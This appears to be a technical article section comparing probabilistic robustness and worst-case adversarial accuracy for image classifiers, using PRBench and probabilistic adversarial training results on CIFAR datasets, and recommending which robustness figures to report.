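| Training | Top-1 accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Probabilistic robustness, radius 0.03 | Probabilistic robustness, radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Tail risk (CVaR) | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 68.27% |
| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% |
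| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |
| Adversarial (TRADES) | 83.34% | 48.99% | 99.55% | 94.55% |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.55% | 44.77% | 99.63% | 94.72% |

PGD training has better noise figures than standard training at both radii, but these figures cover only images that the network classifies correctly before noise is added, and the PGD network misclassifies three times as many images as the standard one. Multiplying each figure by top-1 accuracy gives the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both before and after noise is added. Standard training has the higher share at radius 0.03, about 93% compared with 84%, and PGD training has the higher share at radius 0.12, about 80% compared with 45%.

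These products leave out images that the network classifies correctly only after noise is added. Including them could add at most 5 percentage points for standard training and 16 for PGD training, so the ranking at 0.12 is certain. The ranking at 0.03 is very likely but not certain, because it would reverse only if noise that small corrected more than half of the PGD network's mistakes.

The average also doesn't show how unevenly the failures are spread. In the standard network, 89.82% of correctly classified images had a measured failure rate of at most 1% at radius 0.03, and the mean failure rate was 2.36%. The remaining tenth must therefore have averaged between 14% and 23%.

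Zhang and colleagues drew only 100 perturbations per image, which is enough to estimate an average over thousands of images but too few to judge each image reliably. An image passes the 1% tolerance if at most one of its 100 perturbations fails, and an image with a true failure rate of 2% still passes 40% of the time.

Adversarial training increased probabilistic robustness here, unlike in most of NPAQ's less certain counts for small binarized networks.

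### Probabilistic adversarial training

The highest probabilistic robustness usually comes at some cost to worst-case accuracy. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (September 2026), Zhang and colleagues describe a method designed to raise probabilistic robustness. (The lead author, Andi Zhang, is not the Yi Zhang who led *PRBench*.)

Their method rests on a link between loss and failure. If a network misclassifies an input, the correct class has a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy loss is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the average loss under random noise is $L$, Markov's inequality gives

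$$S \le \frac{L}{\ln 2}.$$

An average loss of 0.05 guarantees an adversarial share of at most 7.2%. The paper expresses its bound as a distance between two probability distributions, but the extra terms cancel, leaving the average loss under noise, which ordinary noise training reduces.

The algorithm goes further than noise training by using a random walk to find nearby inputs with high loss. It then weights each input by $e^{-\beta \cdot \text{loss}}$, so that those with higher loss count for less. Large values of $\beta$ would almost eliminate the difficult inputs, so the paper suggests a small value such as 0.001. At that value, an input with a loss of 10 still gets 99% of the weight of an input with no loss, so in practice the method is close to unweighted adversarial training on randomly sampled attacks.

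The table compares it with PGD training for a ResNet-18.

| Images | Training | Top-1 accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack | Probabilistic robustness, scale 0.1 | Probabilistic robustness, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | Probabilistic | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 54.50% | 22.48% | 89.27% | 46.90% |
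| CIFAR-100 | Probabilistic | 53.54% | 17.50% | 90.77% | 59.78% |

The new method had the highest probabilistic robustness at scales 0.1 and 0.2 for both network designs and both image collections tested. Its advantage was small at 0.1 and larger at 0.2. On CIFAR-10 at scale 0.2, it scored 3.6 percentage points higher than PGD training under noise but 13.3 points lower under attack.

In many of these results, probabilistic robustness is higher than top-1 accuracy. Its definition uses the true label, so the figures must leave out images that the network misclassifies before noise is added. Multiplying robustness by accuracy gives the share of images classified correctly both before and after noise, and by this measure the new method loses its lead in some cases. On CIFAR-10 at scale 0.1, for example, the share is 79.4% for clean logit pairing, another form of adversarial training, and 78.8%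 for the new method.

The weights may also matter less than the paper suggests. Removing them barely changed the result for the smaller CIFAR-100 network at scale 0.2, from 59.78% to 59.83%, but reduced the result for a larger network from 67.12% to 63.98%. Weights so close to equal seem unlikely to cause a three-point difference, so part of that drop may be chance variation between training runs.

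### Whether probabilistic robustness needs its own training

Zhang and colleagues conclude in *PRBench* that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve probabilistic robustness, because adversarial training already improves it a great deal. They call this a bold hypothesis and say it does not make those methods obsolete.

The evidence is weaker when misclassified images count as failures. Adversarial training reduces accuracy, and the images that the trained network gets wrong are probably among the hardest. The next table shows probabilistic robustness under uniform noise multiplied by top-1 accuracy for the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It includes a network trained with Gaussian noise, which had a top-1 accuracy of 93.32%.

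| Noise radius | Standard | Gaussian noise training | PGD training | KL-PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 92.6% | 92.8% | 83.5% | 87.2% |
| 0.08 | 72.3% | 89.8% | 82.1% | 85.7% |
| 0.10 | 58.5% | 86.0% | 81.0% | 84.5% |
| 0.12 | 44.6% | 79.6% | 79.5% | 82.9% |

By this measure, simple noise training does best of these four at the first three radii and about as well as PGD training at the fourth. It is also the fastest, at 3 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 30 for PGD, 61 for tail-risk training and 160 for the hybrid method. When the test noise is Gaussian instead of uniform, PGD training does better than simple noise training at radius 0.12, 76.7% to 65.8%.

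Results from other networks also vary. For a large pretrained transformer on CIFAR-10, the figure at radius 0.12 is 86.7% with standard training, 89.1% with uniform noise training and 85.6% with PGD training. For a ResNet-18 on 50 classes of ImageNet photographs, the figures are 69.9% with standard training, 72.0% with Gaussian noise training and 58.8% with PGD training. On CINIC-10, a larger collection similar to CIFAR-10, a network with standard training classifies only about 1% of images correctly both before and after noise at radius 0.12. The share is 61% with PGD training and 44% with Gaussian noise training.

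The hypothesis is therefore most convincing for a developer who needs protection from attacks as well as noise. If only moderate noise matters, a network trained with noise can classify more images correctly, and training it takes much less compute.

*PRBench* also reports a generalization error, the drop in a score from training images to test images. At radius 0.03, it is 11.4 percentage points for PGD training and 6.24 for standard training. The PGD network's test score is 99.63%, so a drop of 11.4 points would put its training score above 100%. *PRBench* must therefore have used different images for the generalization error and the 99.63% score, perhaps by including misclassified images in the former. In that case, much of the drop is an ordinary loss of accuracy on new images, and it is weak evidence about whether robustness itself carries over.

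### Attackers and accidents

Worst-case measures are useful because attackers do not choose perturbations at random. Someone with a copy of a network needs only one adversarial input and can follow the network's gradients to find it, so the rarity of such inputs gives no security against that attacker. A ten-step attack reduced the accuracy of the standard network in *PRBench* to 0.01%. If one in a million nearby inputs were adversarial, an attacker guessing at random would need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of success, while an attacker using gradients might need only ten steps.

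The argument for frequency measures is that nobody aims accidental noise at a network's weakest point. Zhang and colleagues note that many applications only need to keep the risk of failure below an acceptable level. Mu and Lim add that ruling out every adversarial input is so strict a requirement that scores stay low. In *PRBench*, the highest accuracy any ResNet-18 reached on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 49.05%. Under a rule that allowed no failures, all of those networks would be rejected, even for uses where nobody has a reason to attack.

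Worst-case accuracy also cannot distinguish between networks that all score zero. Networks trained normally and networks trained with uniform noise both scored 0.0% under AutoAttack. Yet with noise of radius 0.12, the first group classified about 45% of images correctly both before and after the noise was added, and the second group about 66%. At radius 0.03, probabilistic robustness hardly distinguishes between the adversarially trained ResNet-18s, because they all scored above 99%.

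A frequency measure is reliable only to the extent that its noise model matches the real noise. In the study of colorectal tissue images, Zhang and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 had higher accuracy than a ResNet-18 and did better on out-of-focus images (72.3% compared with 66.0%), but the two did almost equally poorly under motion blur (40.7% and 40.2%). When the real noise is unknown, the learned noise of Wang and colleagues partly solves this problem.

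An average can also hide failures that recur in one place. If network D's fragile image showed a particular road sign, every car that passed the sign would have an 8% chance of misreading it. This risk would be visible in the tail average but not in the mean of 98.4%.

The two measures bound an attacker's success against one image. An attacker who knows nothing about the network and makes one random attempt succeeds with probability $S_i$. An attacker with full knowledge and unlimited computing power succeeds whenever an adversarial input exists. Real attackers usually fall between these extremes. With an adversarial share of 0.1%, at least one of 100 random attempts succeeds about 10% of the time, and an attacker who learns from the network's outputs can do better.

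### Which figures to report

| Question | Figure |
|---|---|
| How often is the network right when its inputs are noisy? | Tower robustness, which includes misclassified images |
| How stable are predictions that start out correct? | Mean probabilistic robustness |
| How many images meet a safety tolerance? | Threshold figure |
| How unreliable are the most fragile images? | Tail average |
| How often can an attacker with a copy of the network succeed within a given limit? | Worst-case accuracy |
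| How large a change can each image withstand? | Distribution of the smallest fooling change |

A basic report should include top-1 accuracy, tower robustness at several noise strengths, a tail average, and worst-case accuracy with the attack's name and limit. It needs several noise strengths because the ranking of standard and PGD training reverses between 0.03 and 0.12. It needs the attack's name because a stronger attack can lower the score. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 with tail-risk training scored 33.45% under 20-step PGD and 0.0% under AutoAttack.

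The same summaries apply to language models, with prompts in place of images and the probability of a harmful answer in place of $S_i$. The average over prompts describes ordinary use, and the tail describes the most dangerous prompts. Deployment forecasts estimate this tail for larger numbers of users.

If possible, testers should also publish the results for each input: whether the original answer was correct, how many random changes they tried, how many caused a failure, and the smallest change that made the network fail. Other people can then calculate the summaries for the tolerance or limit their application requires.
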